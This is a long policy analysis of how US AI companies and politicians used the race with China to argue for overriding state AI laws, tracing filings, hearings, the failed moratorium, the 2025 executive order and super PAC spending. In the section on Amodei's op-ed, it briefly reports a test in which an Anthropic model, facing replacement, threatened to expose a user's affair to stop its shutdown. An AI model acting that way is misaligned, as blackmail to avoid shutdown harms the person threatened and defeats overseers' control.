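The United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in model quality. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic was campaigning for tighter chip controls when it published those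 figures, but Chinese developers also describe a shortage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*, DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. A country whose best model is six months behind can therefore be much further behind in its ability to run that model for millions of people.

China leads in electricity. Lehane told Brunswick Review that China had built more nuclear power in ten years than the United States had in 40. Anthropic lists cheap, abundant energy among the strengths of Chinese developers.

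It is harder to tell which country leads in adoption abroad. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that businesses were using Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed ones, but it also feared that China could win poorer markets with models that were cheap and good enough. Price favors the Chinese developers. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. Many buyers will care more about lower costs than about a six-month lead in capability.

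The two countries are also investing differently. The leading American developers have bet on ever more computing power, while China has had to work around limits on its hardware. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls these "divergent national strategies".

A company can therefore choose the measure that fits its request. It can cite the small gap between models to make any delay look dangerous, China's power plants to ask for public money, or the American lead in chips to ask the government to protect that lead. All three can be accurate, but calling America "ahead" or "behind" means little unless the speaker names the measure.

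### China's stated goals

Lehane gave no source for the 2030 date, but it matches an official target. In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's most advanced countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs by 2025. By 2030 China's AI theory, technology and applications were to reach a world-leading level overall, making the country a principal world center of AI innovation. Translators disagree about whether the Chinese phrase for "principal" means "the primary" center or "a major" one, and only the first implies overtaking everyone else.

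The 2030 date comes from an ambitious plan by China's State Council. But the State Council wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT and measured success largely in industrial terms, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. OpenAI's Lehane cited the date in a sentence about America's AI sector approaching artificial general intelligence. A reader could easily conclude that Beijing had set a deadline for building artificial general intelligence first, which is not the plan's goal.

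The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is more recent and concentrates on use. It calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its numerical targets are for adoption, with AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It sets no target for building the world's most capable model. In this respect AI Plus is closer to Microsoft's account of the contest, which stresses diffusion, than to Lehane's.

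Published plans are incomplete evidence because a government does not have to announce its military aims. Anthropic sees China's AI Plus initiative as part of the competition because a country that deploys slightly weaker models faster could gain advantages that outweigh the weakness.

### Whether race talk creates a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the critics' case in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argued that Americans were claiming there was a race to superhuman AI without enough evidence that China was racing, and that such claims could cause one. If American officials believe China is racing, they tell their own developers to hurry. Chinese officials see this and conclude that they must hurry too, which seems to confirm the Americans' belief. Safety suffers on both sides because each government thinks its own caution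 would help the other.

Anthropic also warns that close competition discourages careful testing, but it draws the opposite conclusion, that America should pull far enough ahead to relieve the pressure. That works only if China does not respond by trying harder, because otherwise both countries could spend more and end up just as close.

A related complaint is that the companies offer too few options. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* reluctantly favors an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but argues that there are other choices. Governments could, for instance, agree on limits and still compete for customers.

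The usual reply is that capability matters whatever a government intends. China's armed forces can use a model that its developers built for factories or office work. Anthropic reports that the military has already used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of drones. Amodei pointed out that DeepSeek's researchers answer to an authoritarian government, though he did not regard them as adversaries. On this view, a Chinese company could reach superhuman AI while pursuing ordinary commercial goals, whether or not Beijing planned a race to it.

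This is a good reason to monitor Chinese models and defend against their misuse. It is a weaker reason for American developers to go faster, because their speed does not make Chinese models less capable. Slowing Chinese developers or strengthening American computer networks addresses the danger more directly than dropping a domestic rule.

By 2026 the evidence for a race was stronger than when Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote. Volz and Metz wrote that both governments saw the contest as decisive for military, technological and economic power. The Associated Press reported that Chinese leaders have called for faster development and technological self-reliance, but also want to control the risks and create a global framework for governing AI. This evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because we would expect to see it whether China had been racing all along or American talk and chip controls had provoked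 it into racing.

Lehane had softened his position by then. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported that in May 2026, during a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, he proposed a global system for governing AI that might include China. If the race were truly zero-sum, neither country could gain from such cooperation. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up some kind of AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because America was ahead. His remark fits Anthropic's view that a lead helps negotiations, but it also means that officials see a shared interest with China even as they try to beat it.

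### What "winning" would have to mean

The companies rarely say what would count as winning the race. Amodei comes closest with the idea that AI will speed up AI research. If it does, the leading developer improves faster because it is ahead, and its lead grows until nobody can catch up.

For that to happen, the boost from better AI would have to outweigh everything that helps the followers. They can hire from the same pool of researchers, read published work and train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says distillation is probably only part of the reason Chinese models do so well with less computing power, so stopping it would not necessarily leave them far behind. The United States would also have to turn its advantage into something lasting, such as secure networks or a favorable agreement with Beijing, before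 China caught up.

The gap has not shown such runaway growth. It moved between four and 14 months on Epoch AI's index after 2023, and most estimates for 2026 fall in the lower half of that range. Anthropic expects the effect to become much stronger as AI takes over more of the research, so past gaps may be a poor guide to future ones. A government acting on this theory would be relying on that forecast.

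Falling costs also make it hard for a developer to keep a capability to itself. Amodei guessed that improved methods were cutting the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer seven months behind can match an earlier American model for around 45 percent of the original cost. OpenAI told the White House that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year.

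A temporary lead can still be valuable. Anthropic reported that the makers of Firefox, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A defender who gets such a model six months before an attacker has six months to make repairs, though the benefit depends on using that time well.

Anthropic concedes that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and prefers to describe an ongoing contest for advantage. This description is easier to defend than Lehane's claim that the race could be "effectively over", but it gives the companies a weaker argument for exemptions, because a contest without an end has no victory after which the country can go back to protecting whatever it gave up to win.

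## The argument that state AI laws help China

The first proposal in OpenAI's filing was to exempt AI companies from some state laws. Lehane presented it as a trade in which companies would open themselves to the federal government in return for legal protection.

### OpenAI's proposed trade

Companies would deal with a single federal office, which Lehane called a "front door". It would be part of the Commerce Department, perhaps as a remodeled AI Safety Institute. Companies that chose to take part would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, and officials could test models on secure federal premises. The office would also check foreign models for back doors and coordinate technical standards for security.

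In exchange, participating companies would get classified threat intelligence, protection for the information they shared and an easier path to government contracts. They would also get "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security. Companies that stayed out would apparently still have to obey those rules, which would give them a reason to join.

Lehane's one example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, saying the company supported federal regulation that kept America in the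 lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. In March 2025 no state was enforcing a law on frontier model security, so Lehane's complaint was about laws that states might pass.

The letter to Wiener was sent in 2024, five months before DeepSeek released R1. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had already been lobbying for, and the dates support this in the case of preemption. The letter also expressed concern about the American lead, so that concern did not begin with R1.

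The terms of the trade favor the companies. Participation would be "purely voluntary and optional", and Lehane does not say which tests a model must pass, or whether a company would lose its protection if its model failed or the company left the program. SB 1047, by contrast, would have imposed duties that courts could enforce. Congress could override state laws and also make federal tests compulsory, which would be closer to what Altman asked for in 2023.

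The proposal is also unclear about how much state law it would displace. It begins by offering companies relief from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures that year, but ends with preemption of rules on frontier model security, a far smaller group. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so it was asking the administration to support a change that only Congress could make. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws reached Congress within months.

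### What Google, Meta and Anthropic wanted

Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, calling the matter "properly a federal prerogative". It also wanted a national approach to privacy law. Unlike OpenAI, it did not offer to participate in a federal program in exchange for relief from state laws, though it separately encouraged the government to develop voluntary tests for major risks.

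Google also wanted limits on liability. It argued that whoever has most control over a step in building or using an AI system should be responsible for that step, and that developers should not answer for misuse by customers or end users, because a developer often cannot see what a customer does with its model. This reasoning is persuasive when the customer runs the model on its own computers, but less so when the developer runs it on its own servers and can monitor use. Google made this request in the part of its filing about foreign rules, but worded it to cover any government.

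Meta sought relief from differing state rules, and PYMNTS found that those who submitted filings generally wanted consistent regulation. Meta's position is unusual because once people have downloaded a model's weights, it cannot recall them or monitor how people use them. A state law that made developers liable for later misuse would therefore be a greater risk for Meta than for a company that sells access to a closed model.

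Anthropic (2025) argued as strongly as any company for keeping China behind, but it did not ask for preemption. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary on the EA Forum discussion site, lists six subjects in the filing, and state laws are not among them. Their absence from a ten-page filing is weak evidence that Anthropic approved of them, but the company endorsed California's next frontier bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

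### The Senate hearing of May 2025

The argument reached a larger audience on May 8, 2025, when Altman and Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee with two other executives. The chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened by saying America had to beat China. He described a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies", and promised a bill to prevent "needless state overregulation".

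Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming most directly linked state laws to competition with China. She said that California, Texas and other states were considering burdensome rules while the US lead over China had shrunk to about six months, and asked Altman how a patchwork of state laws would affect American competitiveness. Altman said it would be "quite bad". He found it hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with "50 different sets of regulation", and said that this would slow the company down when that was in nobody's interest. Lummis asked if anyone disagreed, and neither Smith nor the others did.

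Altman did not say how much a patchwork of state laws would slow OpenAI. Smith gave that kind of evidence about data center permits. He said Microsoft could typically get its state and local permits in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. A senator could compare those delays with the lead over China. The figures also show that a federal rule can cause a longer delay than state ones.

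Michael Intrator described the harm in more detail. He runs CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. In written testimony, he warned that states might define the same terms differently and that companies would then have to consider separate products for different states. He said the cost would put American firms at a disadvantage in "the global AI race". He also told Lummis that a state's rules could prevent the owner of an expensive data center there from making full use of it. Investors do face this risk, but they can reduce it by building in another state. Most of the harm Intrator described would exist even without foreign competitors.

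At the end, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Smith also wanted the federal government to be able to lead, particularly on product safety and "pre-release reviews". Such reviews could require much more of a developer than OpenAI's voluntary program does.

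Smith discussed competition with China at length in his written testimony but did not raise state AI laws. He answered "More electricians" when a senator asked the witnesses what they most needed from the government to win the race.

### The letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI made its case to California that summer, while legislators were considering SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated August 11, Lehane (2025) proposed that the state treat a large developer as compliant with its rules if the developer signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies were better able to bear.

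Near the end of the letter, Lehane wrote that companies in China were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burdened their American rivals with inconsistent standards. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. He did not name a rule from that period or say what difference regulation would have made.

The letter is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's March filing to the White House, in which Lehane complained that some state laws were "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI". In August he offered a European code as a substitute for state law, and noted that OpenAI was the first American AI company to announce that it would sign. These positions are not strictly contradictory, because the code covers developers of general-purpose models, while European AI law as a whole goes much further. But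 a Chinese company can decline to sign the code, just as it can ignore California law. If America can keep its lead under voluntary European duties, it should also be able to keep it under similar duties from California, unless the two sets conflict.

The safety argument for the proposal is stronger. Lehane pointed out that federal agencies can run tests that states cannot, because the tests require classified information and national security expertise. That is a good reason for California to leave such tests to the federal government, but it doesn't justify dropping duties that need no classified knowledge, such as publishing a safety policy or protecting employees who report dangers.

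In March, Lehane had claimed that state laws let China benefit from "regulatory arbitrage". The term usually means moving or restructuring a business to come under a more lenient regulator. Chinese developers are not doing that when they stay in China and American states regulate their competitors. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, in the newsletter nomadsvagabonds, called OpenAI's own request to Newsom "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage". That criticism fits the federal route better than the European one. The European code is detailed enough for Newsom to compare with a state bill, but the letter does not specify what a federal agreement would have to contain, so a developer might have escaped the state's rules by promising very little.

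### Whether state laws reach Chinese companies

The China argument works only if state laws delay American developers more than Chinese ones. As written, the laws treat both alike. A state can regulate companies that do business there, wherever they are based, so a Chinese company that sells a chatbot to Californians is subject to California law too.

Lehane answers in his filing that such laws are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies", and he is right. California can sue an American company and collect a fine from its bank account, but a company in Hangzhou with no property or staff in the United States can ignore a judgment against it. California law also doesn't apply to that company's work for customers in China.

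Smith told the senators that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, but had altered DeepSeek's open-weight model to remove harmful effects. Even if a state cannot enforce its law against a Chinese developer, it can regulate an American company that offers the developer's model to the public. To do so, the law must put duties on whoever offers a model, not only on developers.

Overall, though, state laws probably cause Chinese developers almost no delay. But the same is true of most American laws, including federal taxes and employment rules. This weakens OpenAI's case, because rejecting every law that is weakly enforced abroad would mean rejecting most laws. The federal government does have tools that states lack, such as barring a foreign company's products from the whole country. That supports binding federal rules, but not a voluntary federal program, which Chinese companies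 could ignore as easily as they ignore California's laws.

So the argument depends on how much state laws slow American developers.

### What 781 bills and SB 53 would cost

Lehane took the figure of 781 bills from a news report and did not break it down by subject, so it can't be used to answer that question. A count of "AI-related" bills includes bills on deepfakes, hiring, insurance and AI in schools, most of which put no duties on frontier developers. Many bills also fail to pass. By August, OpenAI (2025) had put the number at 1,000, in a post that acknowledged that only "some subset" of the bills would make up the patchwork. Few bills in 2025 dealt directly with frontier developers, and the best known were SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

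The large number of pending bills still influenced how people understood OpenAI's request. Bloomberg Government wrote in *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) that federal preemption could eliminate all of them "instantly". That would require a much broader law than the one OpenAI described, because preempting rules on frontier model security would not affect a bill on deepfakes.

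SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a better test because it is the kind of law OpenAI was worried about. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model.

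OpenAI gave no estimate of what this would cost, but its statements suggest the cost is manageable. Lehane told Newsom that the European code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering, so a company that follows the code has already done much of the work. OpenAI's post on the letter added that "Large firms can absorb those costs". This weakens the China argument, because the American lead comes from the large firms.

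If OpenAI needed 100 people to comply with SB 53, each costing $500,000 a year, which is probably an overestimate, they would cost $200 million over four years. Altman told the Senate that Stargate, OpenAI's data center project with its partners, was a $500 billion investment, so the compliance team would cost 0.04 percent as much.

However, compliance takes time as well as money. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who said that teams, technology, internal policies and the committees that review them "slow down development". If the same few researchers have to build a model and document its risks, more money cannot easily make up for the time they spend on the documents. But rules can delay a release without delaying research. Altman complained to the Senate that Europe's rules made OpenAI launch new products later there, but he did not claim that the company's researchers in San Francisco had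 to stop working.

The size threshold helps some Chinese developers, though not because they are Chinese. A standard estimate of the computing used in training multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) that are active at a time by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

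6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about one-thirtieth of the threshold in SB 53, so the law's main duties would not have applied to DeepSeek for this model even if the company had been based in California. They also would not have applied to an American startup that trained a model of the same size.

### How China regulates its own developers

Lehane himself described DeepSeek as "state-controlled," which would mean that it answers to its government in ways that no American state was proposing. The claim that state laws help China may give the opposite impression, that Chinese developers face no such burdens.

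China also has formal rules for AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023, more than two years before SB 53 became law. They require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions that developers should prepare for checking model output. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

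For a public chatbot, these requirements are heavier than SB 53's. A Californian developer can release its model once it has published its safety policy, while a Chinese developer has to satisfy officials about what the model will say. But the Interim Measures do not cover research, or products not offered to the public in China, so they may do little to slow the training of a new model or its release abroad. The Chinese state can also subsidize a developer while regulating it, as Lehane says it does with DeepSeek.

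Chinese developers came within months of the American frontier while working under a national system of registration and content control, which weakens the idea that a country has to leave its developers unregulated to compete. But China's rules would exist whether or not California acted, so they do not change the effect of a California law on the American lead.

### The patchwork argument without China

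Companies have good reasons to want one set of rules, whatever China does. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the country because training a separate version for each state would make little sense. A large state can therefore set rules for people in other states, who had no vote on them. Differing definitions, forms and audits can also cost companies money without making anyone safer.

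How much companies spend on complying with state laws depends on whether the rules conflict. If one state wants an incident report within 15 days and another wants it within three, a company can send both reports within three days. Complying with fifty laws of this kind costs roughly as much as complying with the strictest one, plus some paperwork. The cost rises much faster if states require different tests for the same risk, or if one state demands a disclosure that another forbids. Altman's "50 different sets of regulation" would be a serious problem in that case, but neither he nor Lehane identified two state laws that a frontier developer could not obey at once.

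Small companies have the strongest complaint. A legal team costs about the same whether a company has 20 employees or 20,000, so the burden falls hardest on newcomers. Fortune's critic argued that such expenses could become a "moat" that protects established companies like OpenAI from competition. But exempting small developers solves most of that problem. Lehane asked Newsom for such an exemption, and SB 53's revenue threshold largely provides it. Preemption would also relieve the largest companies, which OpenAI says can afford to comply.

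The only large cost estimate in the hearing record is for state privacy laws. In a written answer after the hearing, Smith cited the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which estimated that a patchwork of these laws would cost over $1 trillion in ten years, including $200 billion for small businesses. Privacy laws affect almost every company that holds customer data, so the estimate is weak evidence of what laws aimed at a few AI developers would cost. Smith also cited it to support a comprehensive federal privacy law, which would give companies a single set of duties. OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, would have exempted participating companies from state rules on frontier model security and given them a voluntary partnership instead.

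## The campaign for a federal override of state laws

In May 2025, two months after the companies submitted their filings, House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. The original text, quoted in Hung (2026), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The House narrowed the moratorium slightly before passing the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the revised version covered systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

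The moratorium went well beyond the trade OpenAI had proposed. It covered software for hiring and setting rents as well as frontier models, and it required nothing from companies in return.

### Where the moratorium came from

The idea of a federal override predates the filings. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an investigation by the newsletter Obsolete, traces it to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium", a phrase Cruz echoed when he questioned Altman a year later. In December 2024, a House task force raised the possibility of combining preemption with a strong federal standard. Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-chair, said in February 2025 that "We can't preempt something with nothing", but he later became a leading supporter of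 a moratorium that included no federal standard to replace the state laws.

Meta and a16z had joined OpenAI and Google in asking for preemption. Meta wanted it for state laws "that conflict with the Administration's pro-innovation agenda". TechNet, a trade association, came closest to what the House passed by asking for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until the government adopted national standards. Its members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, although Anthropic's own filing did not mention preemption.

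People who worked on the issue disagree about who got the measure into the bill. A lobbyist speaking to Obsolete called it a "fluke" that came from a16z, and said the biggest companies also wanted it but feared looking greedy if they asked. A consultant to the measure's opponents described a coordinated effort by technology companies that were already facing state bills. Both spoke anonymously, and both accounts could be true if a16z made the request and the others joined in once the measure had a chance of passing.

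The biggest companies had joined the campaign by June. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, says that the trade association INCOMPAS was lobbying for the ban on behalf of members including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft had not mentioned preemption in its filing, but Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists it with Meta among the companies that made the moratorium their top priority.

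OpenAI was less direct. Altman said on the podcast Hard Fork that a patchwork of state laws would be "a real mess", but that AI still needed some regulation. Lehane supported preemption in a LinkedIn post.

### How supporters used China

Cruz led the effort in the Senate, and his committee titled its fact sheet "Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race". Brett Guthrie chaired the House committee responsible for the measure. He argued that regulating "like Europe or California regulates" would make America uncompetitive in its "battle against China", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Neil Bradley of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that a patchwork of state laws would give China "a leg up".

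Administration officials used similar language without always naming China. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the ban essential "to stay ahead of our adversaries". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that light federal rules would "help rather than hobble the U.S. in winning the AI race". Microsoft's chief government lobbyist, Fred Humphries, gave a business reason, warning against 50 states with "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

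The politicians also drew on what the companies had told them. After the May hearing, Cruz said that all four executives had agreed it would be "disastrous" to adopt heavy European-style regulation, whether federally or through a patchwork of states (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). But he had asked them about an extreme case, so their answer is weak evidence of their views on a narrow law, such as one that makes developers publish their safety plans. When Cruz also asked the witnesses how important DeepSeek was, Altman replied, "Not a huge deal," although two months earlier his company had cited DeepSeek to the White House as evidence that America's lead was shrinking.

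Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs INCOMPAS, made the longest version of the China argument in *Empowering States and Securing America's Leadership in the AI Era*. He compared the AI race to the nuclear and space races. American companies had invested $110 billion in AI in 2024, he wrote, twelve times as much as China, but the lead was "fragile". He argued that China had a "single, unified national approach", while a patchwork of state rules could slow America.

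The moratorium would not have given America a unified approach, because it contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. Pickering responded that a pause "starts the clock" and pushes Congress to act, but the precedent he cited suggests otherwise. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Cruz had also held up as a model, temporarily banned certain taxes on internet commerce. Congress extended the ban and eventually made it permanent. A company content with having no rules has little reason to press Congress for new ones once the states can no longer act.

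In a later statement, INCOMPAS's *Cruz AI Framework* (2025), Pickering said that the race against China was not California's, New York's or Colorado's, but "an American race that requires a national plan". This argument supports a strict federal law just as well as a lenient one.

American Edge, an advocacy group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told Punchbowl News that it was spending at least $1 million on cable and digital advertising for the moratorium. Its recent advertisements featured American manufacturers, one of whom said, "we can't let China get the upper hand."

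### Amodei's op-ed

Amodei opposed the moratorium, although he wanted to keep China behind at least as much as its supporters did. In a New York Times op-ed in June 2025, he called the motives behind it understandable and acknowledged the fear that inconsistent state laws "could compromise America's ability to compete with China". But he thought a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off".

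Amodei's main objection was that states would lose the power to act while the federal government had no plan. He described a test in which an Anthropic model, facing replacement, threatened to reveal a user's affair unless the user called off the shutdown. Amodei wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish their policies for testing models and the steps they take to reduce risks. Under his proposal, states could pass narrow transparency laws in the meantime, and the federal standard could supersede them once Congress had written it.

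Amodei also cited competition with China to support his proposal. He praised the administration's limits on chip exports and wrote that the government should be able to "beat China" and build safe AI, and that transparency would help with both. He gave more support for the claim that transparency would do little harm than for the claim that it would help America win. Anthropic also had an interest in the rule because it already published much of this information voluntarily and would have spent less on compliance than a competitor that did not publish it.

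### The vote of 99 to 1

The moratorium had to change to get through the Senate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Cruz therefore tied the ban to funding, so that a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to qualify for a share of $500 million in new federal broadband money. Obsolete points out that a state accepting the new money would also have risked its share of the existing $42.5 billion program.

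The offer was harder to refuse for small rural states, many of them Republican. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the program, but Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's only 0.3 percent. The states where most frontier developers worked had the least to lose by refusing, so the measure might have left California's laws in force while suspending Montana's.

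Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against unauthorized AI copies of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some laws, including ones on children's online safety. But even those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition likely to lead to lawsuits. The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and Blackburn joined senators from both parties in moving to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on July 1, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

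Opposition to the ban was weaker than the lopsided vote to remove it suggests. Even Cruz, who had written the measure, voted to delete it. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, attributed the result to how the ban had been shaped to fit the budget rules, not to near-unanimous dislike of preemption. The measure was already in trouble before the vote, because Republicans could lose only three of their own senators and at least four had expressed reservations.

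Those Republicans could believe that America had to beat China and still think that a state's existing protections mattered more than any speed gained from the ban. Blackburn talked about Tennessee's artists, Rick Scott of Florida about letting states innovate, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin about the length of the ban. Outside the Senate, 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties also opposed it.

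### From the Action Plan to the executive order

Three weeks later, the White House published its AI Action Plan with a weaker version of the same idea. The plan advised agencies that give out AI-related money to consider a state's regulatory climate and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. But it said the federal government should respect states' right to pass prudent laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. The passage on state laws does not mention China, although the plan as a whole is about winning a race.

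It was outside groups that tied state AI laws to the race with China. That week, R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* warned that America would lose the race unless Congress acted against pending state measures. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that in August OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing another push in Washington, after five states including Texas and California had passed significant AI laws.

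In September, Cruz released a legislative framework along with his SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies seek relief from federal rules that they said held them back. In November, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly supported them the next day. According to the Center for American Progress, he wrote that AI investment had made the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that state overregulation threatened it. He also warned that China would easily catch up without a single federal standard, an argument Lehane had made in March. Congress still left preemption out of the defense bill.

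On December 11, 2025, Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order which stated that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that excessive state regulation was getting in the way. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose access to leftover broadband money, which revived part of the pressure the Senate had rejected in July. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

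A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, and few federal laws deal with frontier models. The order could still influence state legislators who feared a lawsuit or a loss of funds, but it did not give companies the nationwide exemption they wanted. In 2026, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* reported that preemption efforts had repeatedly failed and that the White House's latest proposal to Congress would be hard to pass.

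### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

OpenAI spent just under $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and nearly $3 million in 2025, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile of Lehane by a group that monitors corporate influence. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $1.02 million, its highest quarterly total up to then. These figures cover all of OpenAI's federal lobbying, including on copyright and infrastructure, so they do not show how much it spent on preemption.

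Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that it raised $125 million in 2025, more than 40 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying that year. Its main backers include a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Brockman and his wife gave the group $25 million. Brockman also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., and OpenAI described this second donation as personal.

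OpenAI says it does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. Lapowsky writes that the group started with Lehane's input and copied the model of a cryptocurrency super PAC he had helped set up. OpenAI may be legally separate from the PAC, but its president was one of the largest donors and its policy chief was involved in the early conversations.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, and was running for Congress. The group spent over $8 million against him, more than half of the $15 million that its Democratic arm had spent in ten House primaries by July 2026. In June Bores lost the primary with 35 percent of the vote, just over 4,000 votes behind Micah Lasher. The spending may have decided such a close race, but Lasher also had the support of Jerry Nadler, a prominent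 New York Democrat, so the effect of the spending is unclear from the result alone.

The group's attack ads accused Bores of helping immigration authorities deport people, because he had once worked for Palantir. The ads appealed to Democratic voters' anger over deportations, although a Palantir co-founder was helping to pay for the ads. A donor who believed that state AI laws would make the United States lose the AI race to China could thus fund a campaign about deportations. Bores thought the group had announced its opposition to him more than a year before the election to scare other legislators away from writing AI laws.

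China did appear in the wider publicity against AI regulation. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* quotes a New York Post columnist, Lydia Moynihan, who claimed that socialists, Hollywood unions and "Chinese government officials" were aligned in trying to slow American AI. Unlike the argument in the filings, which was about the effects of laws, her claim is about who agrees with the critics. That does not show whether the critics are right about a law.

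Meta set up its own super PACs, which concentrated on state elections. By May 2026, tech super PACs with money from Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. State legislators write the laws that Meta wanted Congress to override, and their campaigns are usually much cheaper than congressional ones.

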